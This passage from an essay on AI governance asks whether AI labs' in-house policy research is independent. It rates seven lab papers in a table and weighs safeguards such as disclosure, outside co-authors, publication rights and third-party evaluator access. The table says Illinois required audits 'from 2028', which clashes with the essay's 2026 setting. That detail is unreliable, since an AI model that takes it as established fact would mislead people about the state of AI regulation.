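Yet he also thought in 2024 that the gap between the labs' private abilities and their public products was small, and that outsiders had enough information to argue for urgent action. Officials often dismissed the same argument as hype when it came from a company. He concluded that outsiders could do some policy research better, and that this was true more often of policy than of technical safety work. He still thought companies needed people inside to push for good policies.

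### Testing the papers

One way to judge the teams' independence is to check whether their papers recommended anything against their employer's interests, reported unwelcome findings, and led to action.

| Paper | Cost of its advice to the employer | Unwelcome findings | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's report on releasing GPT-2, 2019 | Moderate: let outsiders study models before release | Readers believed its stories, and detectors were unreliable | OpenAI released the model in full, then kept GPT-3 behind an API |
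| OpenAI's paper on cooperation, 2019 | Low: voluntary commitments and joint research | Competition can make companies neglect safety | Leading labs formed a joint safety forum in 2023 |
| The report on verifying claims by OpenAI staff and others, 2020 | High if adopted: audits, shared incidents and detailed accounts of computing power | Developers' principles were not enough to earn trust | OpenAI expanded external red teaming; Illinois required audits from 2028 |
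| Gabriel's paper on values at DeepMind, 2020 | Possibly high, but with no way to enforce it: developers should not impose their own values | None about DeepMind's products | DeepMind tested one of its ideas in a small experiment |
| DeepMind's classification of harms, 2021 | Low: it ruled out no model | 11 of its 21 risks had already occurred in some form | DeepMind proposed broader tests in 2023 |
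| Anthropic's paper on predictability, 2022 | Moderate: new forms of oversight, including civil-society board members | Developers cannot foresee everything a model will do | Anthropic carried out the red teaming it had recommended |
| Anthropic's red-teaming study, 2022 | Moderate: publish data that could embarrass the company | All its assistants produced some harmful replies | Anthropic published 38,961 attempts |

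The papers did more than advertise their companies. Anthropic published evidence against its own assistants, and OpenAI's staff helped propose audits that could expose OpenAI. But none of the seven papers recommended that the company behind it abandon a product or stop training larger models. The GPT-2 report defended a delay that OpenAI had already chosen. The most demanding proposals were addressed to the whole industry, which made them easier for a company to accept because its competitors would face the same demands.

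DeepMind's classification also left out Gebru and her co-authors' question of whether developers should build such large models at all. DeepMind's staff may simply have disagreed with them, and two papers are too few to establish a rule.

The table has a more serious limitation, which is that it can't include work that a company suppressed. If researchers wrote 20 critical papers and reviewers blocked 15, readers would see the same five papers as if the researchers had written only five and the company had approved them all. Researchers may also never have started papers they expected the company to refuse. The last column doesn't prove influence, since audits and testing institutes had many other supporters. The cost ratings are judgements. A fair comparison would also need to show how often companies follow advice from universities.

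### Safeguards

Disclosure is the easiest protection to introduce. Hagendorff and Meding found an explicit conflict-of-interest statement in only three of the more than 10,000 papers they examined. NeurIPS began to require financial disclosures in 2020. But Hagendorff and Meding also cite psychological research which found that disclosure can make readers trust an expert more and make the expert feel freer to exaggerate. A lab's policy paper usually names the authors' employer on the first page, so it would be more useful to know what changes company reviewers had asked for.

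Outside co-authors offer stronger protection because the company does not control everyone involved. Gebru's paper reached the public partly because Emily Bender, a university linguist, could publish it without Google's permission. But according to a note in the paper, some of its seven authors had to remove their names at their employer's request. An outside co-author can get a paper published without protecting the employees who worked on it. The outsider must also be willing to fall out with the company, which is harder for someone who needs its models for the next project.

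A guaranteed right to publish deals with the problem more directly, though a funder can still decline to pay for later work. OpenAI offered Brundage's new organisation funding, API credits and early access to models, and told him it would not review his work before publication. He had not yet accepted when he announced his departure, because the support might still affect his independence or make others doubt it.

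More recent arrangements still restrict what outsiders may report. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's, but told its own employees not to share details such as model designs. OpenAI ran a trial with METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, according to The Wall Street Journal. Companies have legitimate secrets, so banning all redactions is unrealistic, but a contract could limit them to specified subjects and let a third party settle disputes.

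The Abdallas would go further and separate researchers from company money as far as possible. The main difficulty, as they recognise, is that critics often cannot study a system without its owner's permission, so they propose legislation that forces companies to give unaffiliated academics access. This would stop companies from choosing who examines them, which disclosure and outside co-authors do not do, but somebody would still have to pay for the research and decide which academics qualify.
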